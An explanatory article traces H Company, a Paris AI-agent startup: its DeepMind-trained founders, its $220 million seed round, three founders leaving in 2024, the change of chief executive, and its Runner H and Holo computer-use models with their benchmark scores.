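# H Company: its founders, the departure of three of them in 2024, and its leadership since

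## The five founders and the $220 million seed round, to May 2024

H Company is a Paris startup that builds AI agents. Charles Kantor, who came from Stanford University, founded it with four researchers from Google DeepMind. They first called it Holistic, or Holistic AI, and renamed it H in May 2024, when they announced a $220 million seed round. Sifted, a news site on European startups, later reported that three of the four researchers had left by August 2024. In June 2025, a former Palantir executive replaced Kantor as chief executive.

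An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in several steps by taking actions. For example, a chatbot can explain how to reorder printer paper, while an agent would check the stock, open the supplier's page and fill in the order. Multi-agent research, an older and more academic subject, is the study of learning systems that compete or cooperate. It often uses game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A seed round is a startup's first large sale of shares or convertible debt to investors. A convertible bond (the press also writes "convertible note") is a loan to a company that can turn into shares under set conditions, such as a later funding round.

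### What the founders had done before

Laurent Sifre had worked on more famous projects than any of the other founders. He finished a doctorate in applied mathematics at École Polytechnique in 2014 and joined DeepMind the same year, according to his speaker biography for Slush, the Helsinki startup conference. He co-wrote the 2016 *Nature* paper on AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. AlphaGo combined a search through possible continuations with two neural networks. One network proposed moves and was trained first on human games, then on games against itself. The other estimated which player would win from a given position. The program won 99.8% of its games against other Go programs. It also beat Fan Hui, the European champion, by five games to none, the first time a computer had beaten a professional on the full board without a handicap.

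Sifre's other well-known result was closer to the business H was entering. He was the last-named author of *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), usually called the Chinchilla paper. A large language model (LLM) learns to predict text, and a laboratory with a fixed amount of computing power can use it to train a bigger model or to train on more text. Training takes roughly C = 6ND arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, it learns from. The team trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and found that N and D should both grow with about the square root of C. With four times the computing power, a laboratory should therefore train a model about twice as large on about twice as much text.

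Laboratories had been enlarging their models much faster than their data. To test the rule, the team trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. That took about as much computing as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad test of exam questions, against 60% for Gopher. Developers have since gone well past Chinchilla's ratio of text to parameters, because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run. The startup was about to spend much of its money on computing, so it was useful to have a founder who had studied how to divide computing between model size and data.

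Karl Tuyls and Julien Pérolat came from a different part of DeepMind. Tuyls was a research director there, and both men worked on game theory and multi-agent research, according to Dillet's 2024 TechCrunch article, *French AI Startup H Raises $220M Seed Round*. Their best-known joint work is DeepNash, a system that plays the board game Stratego, which they and their colleagues published in *Science* in 2022 with Pérolat as first author. Stratego is hard for a computer because each player hides the identities of 40 pieces from the other, so a program cannot simply search ahead from a known position, as AlphaGo did, and has to bluff and avoid becoming predictable.

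The DeepNash team aimed for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing alone. In games like Stratego, ordinary self-play tends to cycle, with each new strategy beating the last but losing to an older one. To avoid this, the team repeated three steps. They changed the game's rewards to penalise play that strayed from a reference strategy, let the system learn until its play settled, and then made the settled strategy the new reference. DeepNash won 84% of its ranked matches against expert human players on the Gravon games platform, enough for third place in the platform's all-time ranking. It also won at least 97% of its games against existing Stratego programs.

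Daan Wierstra was a founding member of DeepMind, according to Dillet. He also co-wrote *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), which helped make the laboratory's name and was still well known to AI investors in 2024. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error from a reward, here the score in a video game. The team used the same neural network design for seven Atari games, giving it the raw pixels but not the rules. It learned to estimate how much future score each joystick move would bring. It beat earlier methods on six of the seven games and an expert human player on three.

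Kantor's background is less clear. Dillet called him a university researcher at Stanford. A Bloomberg News report reprinted by Advisor Perspectives (2024) described him as a former student of computational mathematics there, and an earlier one, The Star's *DeepMind alumni raise US$200mil funding round for Holistic AI* (2024), as a former "venture resident" at its business school. Sifted used both "researcher" and "student" within days. Stanford's own page, Stanford University's *Charles Kantor*, mentions computational mathematics, an operations role at ICME (the university's institute for computational and mathematical engineering) and the venture residency, but it is plainly promotional and compares him with Sam Altman of OpenAI. These descriptions could all be true at different times, but none mentions a research result of his, which set him apart from the other four founders.

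### Titles and dates that do not quite agree

On 20 January 2024, before the company had announced anything, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that Sifre and Tuyls had given notice at DeepMind and were discussing a funding round of more than €200 million (*Google DeepMind scientists in talks to leave and form AI startup*, 2024). The company's working name was Holistic, and PYMNTS, a payments and technology news site, repeated Bloomberg's warning not to confuse it with Holistic AI, an unrelated London software firm.

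Accounts of the founding date differ by a few months. Crowdfund Insider's *France*, which closely follows the company's announcement, gives late 2023. A May 2024 Sifted article, reposted by the Italian finance site BeBeez, says "earlier this year", and Slush's biography of Sifre says he left Google in early 2024 to co-found the company. Most likely, the founders began planning in late 2023, while Sifre and Tuyls were still at DeepMind, and the company took shape over the winter.

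Before the May announcement, Business Insider's *Holistic, a Paris-based AI startup founded by ex-DeepMind staffers* described Kantor and Tuyls as co-chief executives, drawing on a leaked investor presentation. In the announcement, Kantor was the only chief executive.

| Founder | Title in the announcement, 21 May 2024 | Title in Business Insider's earlier report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Charles Kantor | Chief executive | Co-chief executive |
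| Karl Tuyls | Chief research and operations officer | Co-chief executive |
| Laurent Sifre | Chief technological officer | Chief LLM officer |
| Daan Wierstra | Chief scientist, "joining soon" | not given |
| Julien Pérolat | Chief multi-agent officer | not given |

The change may have been only tidying up before a launch. On the day of the announcement, Carl Fritjofsson of Creandum, a Stockholm venture firm that had invested, still wrote that Kantor and Tuyls led the company. *Backing H Company* (Fritjofsson, 2024) gave the title of chief executive only to Kantor.

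The company presented Wierstra as a founder and its future chief scientist before he had started. A day earlier, Sifted's *UiPath is investing $35m in French AI startup Holistic* (2024) had named Tuyls, Sifre, Pérolat and Kantor as founders, but not Wierstra.

### The plan

H described its product as "frontier action models". The company and its backers used "action model" to mean a model that produces the steps in a piece of work, where a language model produces text. In the BeBeez report, Daniel Dines, co-founder of UiPath, described models that complete a series of tasks to automate complex workflows. UiPath sells robotic process automation (RPA), software that repeats routine office tasks such as copying figures from one form to another. Conventional RPA follows a prewritten script. Action models are attractive because they might work out the steps themselves.

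H's founders bet on several agents working together. According to Bloomberg's account in Advisor Perspectives, they told investors that this approach would go "beyond" current language models and produce AI capable of planning and memory. As Fritjofsson described it, developers would train specialised agents in particular environments, sometimes games, where they would learn to carry out long sequences of actions. The agents would then collaborate and learn from one another, which Fritjofsson expected to improve memory and reasoning and reduce fabricated answers. H would apply the method to one industry at a time.

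The founders' record was good evidence that they could do multi-agent research, but much weaker evidence that such research was the right way to automate an office. DeepNash could play an enormous number of games against itself because Stratego has fixed rules, takes very little computing power to simulate and ends with a clear winner. An insurance claim or a purchase order has none of these properties, so a designer would first have to build a practice environment and decide what counts as success. Bloomberg noted at the time that multi-agent methods had so far been used mostly in video games.

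H's ultimate goal was artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Kantor said that H was working toward "full-AGI", and the investor presentation promised "genuine AGI capabilities". Coverage of the company defined the term inconsistently. SiliconANGLE's *H, a new Paris-based AI startup, raises $220M from prominent investors* (2024) explained it as software on par with humans across a wide range of tasks, while the Bloomberg report in The Star described systems that outperform humans on all tasks. H also meant to serve both consumers and businesses. These were broad aims for a company with about 25 engineers and scientists, and they left open which part would come first. Daphni's *H.ai*, an undated note by another French venture firm that invested, names RPA as the first market, which fits the partnership with UiPath.

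### What investors paid for

Accel, an American venture firm and an early backer of Facebook, led the round. According to The Star, Accel had until then avoided startups that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products run. The corporate investors were UiPath, Amazon and Samsung. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, also invested, as did the billionaires Xavier Niel, Yuri Milner and Bernard Arnault, the last through the fund Aglaé Ventures. Tech.eu's *Ex-Deepmind employees raise $220M for "AGI" model* (2024) also lists the French public investment bank Bpifrance and venture firms including FirstMark, Elaia Partners, Eurazeo and Visionaries Club. The company planned to spend the money on researchers and on what its representatives called "vast amounts of compute and data power".

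Part of the $220 million was debt. On 8 May, Bloomberg Law's *DeepMind Alumni Raise $200 Million Round for Holistic AI* (2024) cited unnamed people familiar with the deal, who described a $200 million round of which the first part had closed. They said investors had agreed to provide $80 million as equity and $120 million as convertible debt, which was mainly for buying computing power, at a company valuation of $370 million. The equity investors' share would be about 22% if that valuation includes the new $80 million, or about 18% if it doesn't. The final round was $20 million larger, and H declined to comment on how it was divided between shares and debt, so the $120 million figure describes an earlier version of the deal.

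Suppose an investor lends a startup $10 million through a bond that converts into shares at a 20% discount to the price in the next funding round. A year later, new investors buy shares at $10 each, so the bond converts at $8. Ignoring interest, the lender receives 1.25 million shares, worth $12.5 million at the new price, and the company no longer owes the $10 million. If there is no new round, the bond remains a debt that the company has to repay or renegotiate when it falls due. The founders get money immediately without selling a fixed share of the company, and the lender has a better claim than a shareholder if the company gets into financial trouble. H's actual terms are not public.

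UiPath's stake is the best documented, because UiPath is a listed company and must report it. In its filing for the quarter to April 2024, UiPath disclosed that on 3 May it had agreed to invest approximately $35.2 million, split between shares and convertible bonds. Bloomberg reported $32.5 million on 21 May, probably by transposing two digits, and SiliconANGLE repeated that figure. UiPath may have put a larger proportion of its money into shares than the round's investors did overall. UiPath's *Form 10-Q* (2024) for the quarter to October listed the H bonds at $12.3 million, about a third of the original investment, though this was their estimated value at the time, not the price UiPath paid.

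UiPath invested in H and also planned a commercial relationship with it, which gave the startup a likely route to customers before it had anything to sell. UiPath's involvement was some outside support for the business plan, though less independent than it looks because, as Sifted pointed out, UiPath was one of Accel's portfolio companies.

Everyone else had little to examine except the people, because H was a few months old and had no product. Investors could check whether the founders had done difficult things before, and whether other good researchers would want to work for them. Bloomberg's May report said that investors in such companies were betting on the founders' employment history as much as on the proposed product. An investor with no stake in H told Sifted in early 2025 that a seed round of this kind "essentially relies on backing the founders".

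Daphni invested despite warning in its note that the chief executive was very young, the team setup unusual and the deal expensive. In the same note, it praised the DeepMind researchers and their "unmatched experience in multi-agent models".

In June 2024 the law firm Latham & Watkins, which had advised FirstMark, called the round the largest seed financing in France to date (*Latham Advises FirstMark Capital on US$220 Million Seed Fundraising of H Company*, 2024). AMI Labs, which the AI researcher Yann LeCun founded in Paris after leaving Meta, has since surpassed it, raising $1.03 billion in March 2026, nearly five times as much, when the company was less than three months old. Bloomberg Government's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) put AMI Labs' valuation at $3.5 billion before the new money. In September 2026 Dina reported that another group of former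 DeepMind researchers was negotiating a round of up to $700 million, led by the venture firms Index and Lightspeed (*Former DeepMind world-model researchers’ startup Emulate in talks to raise $700M*, 2026).

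## Three founders leave, August 2024 to spring 2025

In August 2024, three months after the seed round, the US technology news site The Information reported that Tuyls, Wierstra and Pérolat were leaving H. On 23 August, H attributed the departures to "operational differences" in a LinkedIn post. Kantor stayed as chief executive, and Sifre, the only one of H's four DeepMind researchers to remain, stayed as chief technology officer. *Three cofounders leave French AI startup H* (Leprince-Ringuet, Sifted, 2024) noted that H had not yet released a product.

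In the post, H called the decision difficult for everyone, but said all agreed it was best for the company and that investors and partners still fully supported it. PYMNTS's *3 Co-Founders Leave French AI Startup H Amid ‘Operational Differences’* quotes another passage from the post, which said that "almost 40 engineers and researchers" remained committed to the original plan. H also promised a series of models and products before the end of the year. In Bloomberg's *Billionaire-Backed French AI Startup H Loses Most Co-Founders Months After Forming* (2024), Philippe Botteri, a partner at Accel, said that H's roadmap and vision "remained unchanged". Botteri sat on H's board and Accel had led the round, so public doubt from him would have been surprising. UiPath did not respond to Bloomberg's request for comment.

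Two of the three founders who left, Tuyls and Wierstra, had been large shareholders. Sifted's *Revealed* (2025), which drew on the company's creation documents, reported that Kantor, Tuyls and Sifre each began with 27.8% of the shares and Wierstra with 14.4%. Tuyls and Wierstra therefore started with 42.2% between them, before the seed round diluted everyone's stake. Sifted understood that Pérolat, the other founder who left, had a "founding member" role. Startups often make founders earn their shares over several years, so that someone who leaves early gives some of them back. H has not said what happened to Tuyls's and Wierstra's shares.

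### Five explanations

H's phrase was one of two explanations given in August 2024. The other came from Tuyls, in remarks to The Information that the AI news site The Decoder relayed. Three more followed in 2025. Early that year, Sifted quoted unnamed people close to the company. On 3 June, Kantor gave a version to Euronews (Davies, 2025, *France's H Company releases 3 new agentic models*). Gautier Cloix, the former Palantir executive who replaced Kantor later that month, gave another at a Paris conference in July, according to *After founders flee hot French AI startup* (Jones, 2025), an article for the news site Semafor.

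| Who gave it | Date | Explanation | Interest in the matter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H, on LinkedIn | 23 August 2024 | "Operational differences" | Needed to keep its staff, investors and recruits |
| Tuyls, relayed by The Decoder | August 2024 | "Operational and business disagreements" among the founders | Was one of the three, and had started with as many shares as Kantor |
| Unnamed people close to the company, to Sifted | Early 2025 | The three had not been active for months, and some staff never saw them | Unknown, though one of them said the exit was "for the best" |
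| Kantor, to Davies | 3 June 2025 | "Strategic disalignment" | Was a party to the dispute, and was launching products that day |
| Cloix, reported by Jones | 9 July 2025 | The founders wanted to do more theoretical research | Was a new chief executive trying to reassure customers and investors |

Most of these descriptions could refer to the same quarrel. If the researchers wanted more time for research and Kantor wanted something to sell, Kantor could fairly call the dispute strategic, Tuyls could call it a business disagreement, and the company could call it operational. But these terms are broad enough to cover almost any dispute, including one over who was in charge. The Decoder still described Tuyls and Kantor as co-chief executives in August, although the May announcement had named Kantor alone as chief executive. If both men had expected to run the company, they might well have clashed,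 but nobody has reported that they did.

Tuyls's account is also not fully independent of H's, because the two sides had probably agreed on what to say. Tuyls called the split a "very difficult decision for all involved", H called it "a difficult decision for all parties involved", and both used the word "operational". Tuyls's only substantive addition was that the founders had disagreed about the business.

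Cloix was the only one to name something the founders had wanted, which was more theory. Jones paraphrased the remark and did not make clear which founders Cloix meant. Jones described them as having left less than two years after the company's creation, which could include Kantor, but the wish fits the DeepMind researchers much better than Kantor, who had handled investors and strategy. Cloix was working at Palantir during the break-up, so the account is second-hand. But Cloix told Semafor of having been in touch with H's founders and investors for most of the company's life, and could therefore have heard both sides.

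Tuyls's later career gives Cloix's account a little support. According to Supernova's speaker biography, *Karl Tuyls*, Tuyls was to join a leading AI company as a research director in February 2025, and the same page lists Tuyls as director of AI research at Meta. In 2025 imec, a chip technology research centre in Leuven, Belgium, hired Tuyls as a fellow and as its chief technology officer for AI, so the stay at Meta lasted less than a year. In imec's profile of August 2026, Tuyls wants to "look beyond incremental improvements" in language models, which imec presents as a return to more foundational research. But Tuyls was talking about the whole field, two years after leaving H, and the subjects listed included agentic systems, which H builds. There is no reliable account of what Wierstra and Pérolat did after H.

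Kantor told Davies that the three were now "ambassadors of the company". Later biographies of Tuyls offer little evidence of this. Supernova's page has one sentence about H, and imec's profile does not mention it.

The claim that all three had been inactive for months needs to be checked separately for each founder. It is plausible for Wierstra, who may never have started work. On 21 May, Accel wrote in *Building Foundational Models to Generate Actions* (2024) that Wierstra would join "in a few months". Three months later H announced that Wierstra was leaving, and nobody has reported that Wierstra ever started. H may therefore have lost two working founders and a third who had agreed to join but had not yet done so.

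Tuyls and Pérolat already held executive posts in May, so the claim of inactivity would mean more in their case. Supernova's biography dates Tuyls's time at H from April to August 2024. Sifted's sources gave no dates, but if he had been inactive for even two months by 23 August, he had stopped working by late June, about a month after the announcement of the round. The founders would then have fallen out soon after the money arrived, or even before, and investors would have had reason to ask what the company knew in May. Some employees told Sifted they never saw the three, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds. H was hiring quickly and had people in both Paris and London by November, so a new employee could easily have missed a founder who was still working.

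No published account identifies what the founders disagreed about, such as a project, a budget or an appointment, or who first proposed the split. One of Sifted's sources said the three "decided to leave very quickly", and H presented the decision as mutual, so a negotiated exit is more likely than a dismissal. Pérolat and Wierstra do not appear to have publicly explained why they left.

### Staff and money after the split

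The best evidence of how much the departures hurt H is an update note by one of its investors, which Sifted saw in early 2025. The investor called the third quarter of 2024 "challenging" and expected Wierstra's experience to be especially hard to replace. If Wierstra had never started work at H, the company lost a planned head of research but no work in progress. The investor wrote that by the fourth quarter H had "digested" the change in the founding team, with no major departures among the remaining staff.

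The same investor described H's cash position as "very comfortable", with more than three years of funding left. Even if H still had the whole $220 million, it would have to spend less than about $73 million a year to make the money last that long. The founders left after the round had closed, so their departure mainly hurt H's ability to recruit researchers and raise the next round. One investor later told Sifted that everybody had expected H to become the next Mistral, the Paris developer of language models, but that the team "unexpectedly disintegrated a little bit quickly".

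H claimed almost 40 engineers and researchers in August, while the investor counted 35 employees in the third quarter. The investor's number should be larger, because it should also include the rest of the staff. The investor may have counted later in the quarter, after some people had left. Or H may have included contractors, or recruits who had signed but not started, much as it had presented Wierstra in May.

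Berthelot (2024) reported in *French AI startup backed by Arnault plans to raise more funds* that by 21 November, Kantor was claiming a team of 50 engineers and sales employees. In the second half of 2024, H quietly bought Mithril Security, a Paris startup that made open-source tools for building AI agents, according to Sifted's July 2025 investigation. Some of the increase from 35 to 50 may have come from that purchase.

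Accounts also differ on how many people left. Two sources told Sifted that the founders' exit had caused only "two or three" employees to go. Sifted found nine people on LinkedIn who appeared to have stopped working at H in the previous six months. Nine is about a quarter of 35, a large share for a company that had just raised so much money. Sifted did not specify whether the nine included the founders. If they did, six other people had left, some of them perhaps for reasons unrelated to the split. LinkedIn data is also imperfect, since some people update their profiles late or not at all.

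H was therefore still growing, and it could afford to. Headcount is a poor measure of the loss, though, because Tuyls and Wierstra were hard to replace, even for a company that could hire fifteen engineers in a few months.

### Runner H and the attempt to recover

H filled the operations side of Tuyls's job first. Mike Benchimol became chief operating officer just after the three founders left, according to Leprince-Ringuet (2025) in *H Company COO steps down two weeks after new CEO appointed*. He had led operations at Alan, a French insurance startup, and at Checkout.com, a British payments company, and he stayed at H until June 2025. His appointment gave H experience in running a growing company but did not replace the research expertise it had lost.

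The first product, Runner H, followed on 19 November 2024, according to the copy of the announcement published by FirstMark, an investor (*H Company Launches Runner H*, 2024). Runner H was a web agent, part of the wider class of computer-use agents, which read a screen and then click, type and scroll as a person would. A developer described a task in plain language, and Runner H built an automation to carry it out. Developers could create these automations and review past runs in a companion tool, the Studio.

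H aimed the product at an old weakness of scripted automation. A script usually finds each button on a website through a selector, a piece of code that identifies one element of the page. When the site's owner redesigns the page, the selector may no longer match anything and the script stops. In *Runner H* (2025), a later-dated version of the announcement, H said its agent adapted to such changes and repaired its own automations. H's examples were testing an online shop from product search to order confirmation, and filling in identity checks for a financial firm's new customers. In *What is H?*, Davies (2024) also listed robotic process automation, UiPath's own business.

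Two small models did part of the work. One was a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters, which took in both images and text. Given a screenshot and an instruction such as "create account", it had to return the coordinates of a point inside the correct button. The other was a language model with 2 billion parameters, which H had trained for programming and for calling other software. Small models are cheaper to run, which matters because an agent may have to call its model many times in a single task.

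H tested the agent on WebVoyager, a benchmark of tasks on live public websites. OpenAI's GPT-4o model acted as judge, comparing the agent's answer with five screenshots the agent had collected on the way. In H Company's *A Research Update* (2024), H reported these success rates:

| Agent | Success rate on WebVoyager, November 2024 |
| --- | --- |
| Runner H 0.1 | 67% |
| Emergence AgentE, an open-source agent that used only text | 61% |
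| Anthropic Computer Use | 52% |

This was a respectable result for a company about a year old, though even the best agent failed a third of the time. H ran all the agents from the United States at almost the same time, which was sensible because live websites change. But H chose the benchmark, ran its competitors' systems itself and tested Anthropic's through a demonstration interface. It also acknowledged that its agents used "a mix of internal and external models", so the 67% does not measure what H's own small models could do by themselves.

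Runner H differed from the plan that H had presented to investors in May, in which specialised agents would learn from one another. Neither the product announcement nor the research post mentions agents learning together. Cloix may have been right that the researchers wanted to pursue longer-term questions while Kantor wanted a product, which would explain the change. But H may equally have put the multi-agent work aside because Tuyls and Pérolat, who knew most about it, had left.

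H had also promised a series of models and products by the end of the year, but in November it announced a private beta, a test version for selected users, with a waiting list. Asked about the departures that week, Kantor told Berthelot, "This is the past." He also said that H had less money than its competitors and would need to raise more, perhaps "in the next few months". That is compatible with having three years of cash, because how long cash lasts depends on how much a company intends to spend. Sifted's July 2025 history of Kantor's time as chief executive mentions no completed funding round after the seed.

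By early 2025, people close to H disagreed about how well it was doing. One told Sifted that Runner H had received good feedback, which had "calmed" worries about the founders' exit, and that H was in a much better position than six months earlier. Another thought the technology performed well but blamed management for indecision, saying that H had planned some releases and then not made them, and that "the vision is not clear".

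Two sources also complained that H gave investors few updates on its progress, though those with board seats, such as Accel, knew what was going on. Kantor seems to have been secretive even before the split. A person close to him told Sifted that some investors had stayed out of the seed round because they disliked his secrecy. It became a bigger problem after the departures, because shareholders who had backed five founders now had two and heard little about what they were doing.

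OpenAI launched a competing web agent, Operator, at the start of 2025, and Google, Microsoft and Amazon were working on similar products. H had not begun to sell Runner H, partly because most of its team were researchers and engineers, according to Sifted.

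## A new chief executive and a turn to large business customers, May 2025 to December 2026

On 3 June 2025 H released three agents. Only selected testers had been able to use its software until then, through a private beta of Runner H that began in November 2024. Runner H was now what Kantor called an "orchestrating agent". A user typed a request, and Runner H connected to programs such as Google Drive, Notion and Slack and passed parts of the job to other models. Surfer H was a computer-use agent for the web. Tester H did repetitive testing of websites and apps for engineers. According to Sifted's *Secretive AI startup H Company releases series of new agents* (2025), consumers could use a limited Runner H for free, and businesses in the beta had already brought in some revenue.

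H also published Holo1 (Sifted writes "Holo-1"), the model inside Surfer H, for anyone to download. H made it by taking Qwen, an open model from Alibaba Cloud, and training it further on its own mix of data. This is much cheaper than building a large model from scratch, but it meant H had partly moved away from building foundation models, the work Accel had backed it to do a year earlier.

H reported a score of 92.2% on WebVoyager, which tests agents on live websites. Runner H had scored 67% on it in November. Sifted listed 92% for an agent from the startup Laminar, 90.5% for Google's Project Mariner and 87% for OpenAI's Operator. WebVoyager has 643 tasks, so H's lead over Laminar was about one task. Kantor also claimed that Holo1 was on average 5.5 times cheaper than its competitors. That would matter more to a business running thousands of tasks a day, but he did not specify which competitors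 he meant or how H had measured the cost.

### Kantor's replacement

On 11 June, eight days after the launch, Kantor and Sifre announced in H Company's *Governance Update* (2025) that Gautier Cloix, the former head of Palantir in France, would replace Kantor as chief executive and "scale commercial operations". Sifre stayed as chief technology officer. Kantor would stay involved as "an important shareholder", which left him without an operating role.

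H added that "the founders remain fully committed". This referred to Kantor and Sifre, since the other three had left the previous summer, and Kantor's commitment consisted of keeping his shares. Leprince-Ringuet (2025), in *H Company CEO Charles Kantor replaced by former Palantir exec*, reported the same announcement as a departure. H gave reasons for hiring Cloix but none for Kantor stepping down. Benchimol, the chief operating officer, resigned two weeks later, and Leprince-Ringuet reported that Sifre was then the only founder still working at the company.

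Sifted offered an explanation on 4 July in its investigation of Kantor's time in charge. Unnamed sources said he had disagreed with the board over a plan for H to build its own computing infrastructure for AI agents, which would have required raising money in the billion-euro range. One source said the project had already attracted funding offers. Another said the board would have thought it badly timed because of H's recent leadership troubles.

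A billion euros was about five times what H had raised in its seed round, and about three times the $370 million at which investors had reportedly valued the company in 2024. Existing shareholders would have had to accept either a lot of new debt or a much smaller share of H, when it had been selling products to the public for a week. It's easy to see why a board would refuse. The claim about funding offers is harder to assess, because it makes Kantor look good and nobody has named a bank or investor that made one. An old version of Wikipedia's entry on H, preserved on a mirror site as *H (company)*, calls the project "fully funded" and cites Sifted, but Sifted reported only offers.

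H neither confirmed nor denied the dispute. A spokesperson told Sifted that Kantor's reasons for leaving "belong to him", and that the board and leadership team had been talking to Cloix for months about winning large customers. If so, the search for a more commercial leader began well before the June launch and was not prompted by it. The two accounts are compatible, since a board that wanted paying customers could have been recruiting Cloix while Kantor was looking for a billion euros. Choosing between the two plans would then also have meant choosing a chief executive. It is still not public whether the board dismissed Kantor or he resigned after losing the argument.

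A former employee told Sifted that Kantor raised money and was good at it, and that he was "not necessarily the problem here". Kantor was 26, and his previous startup, Klass, which he founded as a student, used AI to monitor insect populations. Cloix had spent ten years selling software to large organisations.

### Cloix's plan

Cloix joined Palantir in 2015, set up its French office and worked with customers including Airbus, according to H's biography of him. He then moved to New York to lead the worldwide rollout of AIP, Palantir's platform for generative AI. He brought to H Palantir's best-known commercial practice, the use of forward-deployed engineers, who work at the customer's site, learn how its staff and systems operate, and build software there. An engineer at H might watch how clerks move an insurance claim through three old programs, build an agent that does the same, and correct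 it when it fails. The engineer also reports what the customer needs, which H can use to improve the product for the next customer.

On 9 July 2025 Cloix told a Paris conference that H would serve two or three large customers that year, probably European companies, and refine its models and product with them before selling more widely. Jones reported that Cloix was also looking to the United States for later expansion, and that some of H's investors had shown interest in becoming customers, among them Amazon, Samsung and the luxury group LVMH, which Bernard Arnault controls. This approach needs a lot of skilled labour for each customer, so a company of about 70 people could not have served many more. It also suited the product, because large companies have many old programs that other software cannot connect to, and a computer-use agent can work with them.

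FDJ United, which runs the French national lottery, partnered with H in November 2025. It is unclear how many other companies followed. H's home page in November 2026, titled *Operational intelligence for the enterprise*, carries the slogan "Trusted by Europe's largest companies", which is poor evidence of how many of them pay H or how much. H has published no revenue figures that would show whether Cloix met his target.

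There is better evidence that H reorganised itself around the plan. By November 2026 forward-deployed engineering was one of its three teams, alongside research and product development, and H was offering to put engineers on a customer's site "from day one". H Company's *H API Documentation* lists three products: a service for running agents, a service for calling the Holo models directly, and HoloTab, a free extension for the Chrome browser. None is called Runner H, though its software may well still be part of the service for running agents.

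H also tried to address the worries large customers would have about software that takes control of a screen. Developers can make an agent wait for a person to approve an action, and H does not store the text and images that customers send to its models. Kantor had already moved in this direction when H bought Mithril Security in the second half of 2024. He told Sifted that H had wanted Mithril's security specialists, and that H's products did not use Mithril's tools for automating websites.

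H grew more slowly under Cloix than before him. An investor counted 35 employees in the third quarter of 2024 and Kantor claimed 70 in June 2025, so the company roughly doubled in nine months. In March 2026 its profile on Welcome to the Jungle, a French recruitment site, listed 75 people in Paris, London and New York, though the profile may have been out of date and the true number higher. H has followed through on the American part of the plan, with what it calls hubs in New York and San Francisco. Job listings on startups.gallery show that it advertised for a US sales director in December 2025 and, the following March, for a global marketing chief who could work remotely from the United States.

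### Money since the seed round

H does not appear to have announced any funding since the $220 million, and the recruitment profile of March 2026 still listed that figure as its total backing. Kantor had expected in late 2024 to raise more, but an investor said soon afterwards that H had three years of cash, which would last until about the end of 2027 if spending stayed as planned.

UiPath has to estimate the value of its H convertible bonds in its regular filings. It valued them at $12.3 million in October 2024, $11.9 million in January 2025, $13.0 million in April 2025, $14.2 million in January 2026 and $14.1 million in April 2026.

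The increase is not good evidence of how well Cloix has done. The bonds gained 9% between January and April 2025, while Kantor was still in charge, and the euro rose by about 9% against the dollar over the same three months. If the bonds are in euros, which is likely for a French company, the exchange rate alone could explain that gain. Unpaid interest building up on the bonds would also raise their value. The values are also UiPath's own estimates, because the bonds are not traded on a market.

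The figures show that UiPath had not written off its loan and saw no reason to cut the loan's value sharply after the change of chief executive. They are a poor guide to what H's shares are worth, because a company can lose much of its value and still be able to repay its lenders. UiPath still held bonds in April 2026. Such bonds usually convert into shares at the next large funding round, so H had probably not completed one by then.

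### From Holo1 to Holo4

H released its models faster than before, with four main generations in about fifteen months and two smaller updates between them. Its first step after Holo1 was to improve how precisely the model clicked. A computer-use agent has to decide what to do next, which H calls navigation, and then find where on the screen to do it, which H calls localization. An agent that correctly decides to press "Submit" still fails if it misses the button. H said that Holo1.5, released in September 2025, was strongest at localization, and that the company got its best results by pairing it with other companies' models, which handled navigation.

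Holo2 was meant to do both jobs. LLM Reference's *Holo2-4B* dates it to 13 November 2025. H again started from a Qwen model, trained it on examples of correct behaviour and then used reinforcement learning. H let anyone use the two smaller versions commercially but limited the largest to research, so a business that wanted to use it had to arrange it with H.

| Model | Release | Scores H reported |
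| --- | --- | --- |
| Holo1, inside Surfer H | June 2025 | 92.2% on WebVoyager |
| Holo2, 30 billion parameters | November 2025 | 83.0% on WebVoyager, 37.4% on OSWorld |
| Holo3, 35 billion parameters | March 2026 | 77.8% on OSWorld-Verified |
| Holo3, 122 billion parameters | March 2026 | 78.85% on OSWorld-Verified |
| Holo4, 27 billion parameters | September 2026 | 85.2% on OSWorld |

Holo2 scored 83.0% on WebVoyager, down from 92.2% for Holo1, but this probably does not mean that the newer model was worse. The 92.2% was the score of a complete agent, whose surrounding software can check the model's work and affect the result. H Company's *Holo2* reports scores by model, so the 83.0% may come from a simpler set-up.

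OSWorld is a broader test than WebVoyager. An agent controls a real Ubuntu desktop and must complete 369 tasks, such as editing a spreadsheet, moving files or changing a setting. OSWorld-Verified, the July 2025 version, corrected more than 300 faults in the original, according to gentic.news' *Holo3-122B-A10B*. The same site gives a human score of 72.4%. Holo3 therefore scored slightly higher than the people who took the test, but it failed about one task in five, a high failure rate for an agent that files expenses or places orders without supervision.

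Holo3's improvement on Holo2's 37.4% is striking even if the two versions of the test differ. H Company's *Holo3* (2026) attributes the gain to a training method that uses what it calls the Synthetic Environment Factory. Coding agents build imitation business websites from a description, along with tasks and scripts that check whether the model completed them. This addresses the main weakness of the 2024 plan, the lack of a ready-made practice environment for office work. But H also moved to a newer Qwen model between Holo2 and Holo3, so the whole improvement can't be credited to its own training.

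H also wrote its own test of 486 office tasks. In one of the harder ones, the agent reads equipment prices from a PDF, compares them with each employee's remaining budget and emails everyone an approval or a refusal. H claimed to lead its competitors on tasks that use a single application, but made no such claim for tasks that use several, which are closer to what a large customer would want to automate. Because H designed both the test and some of the training environments, its models may do better on the test than on a real company's software.

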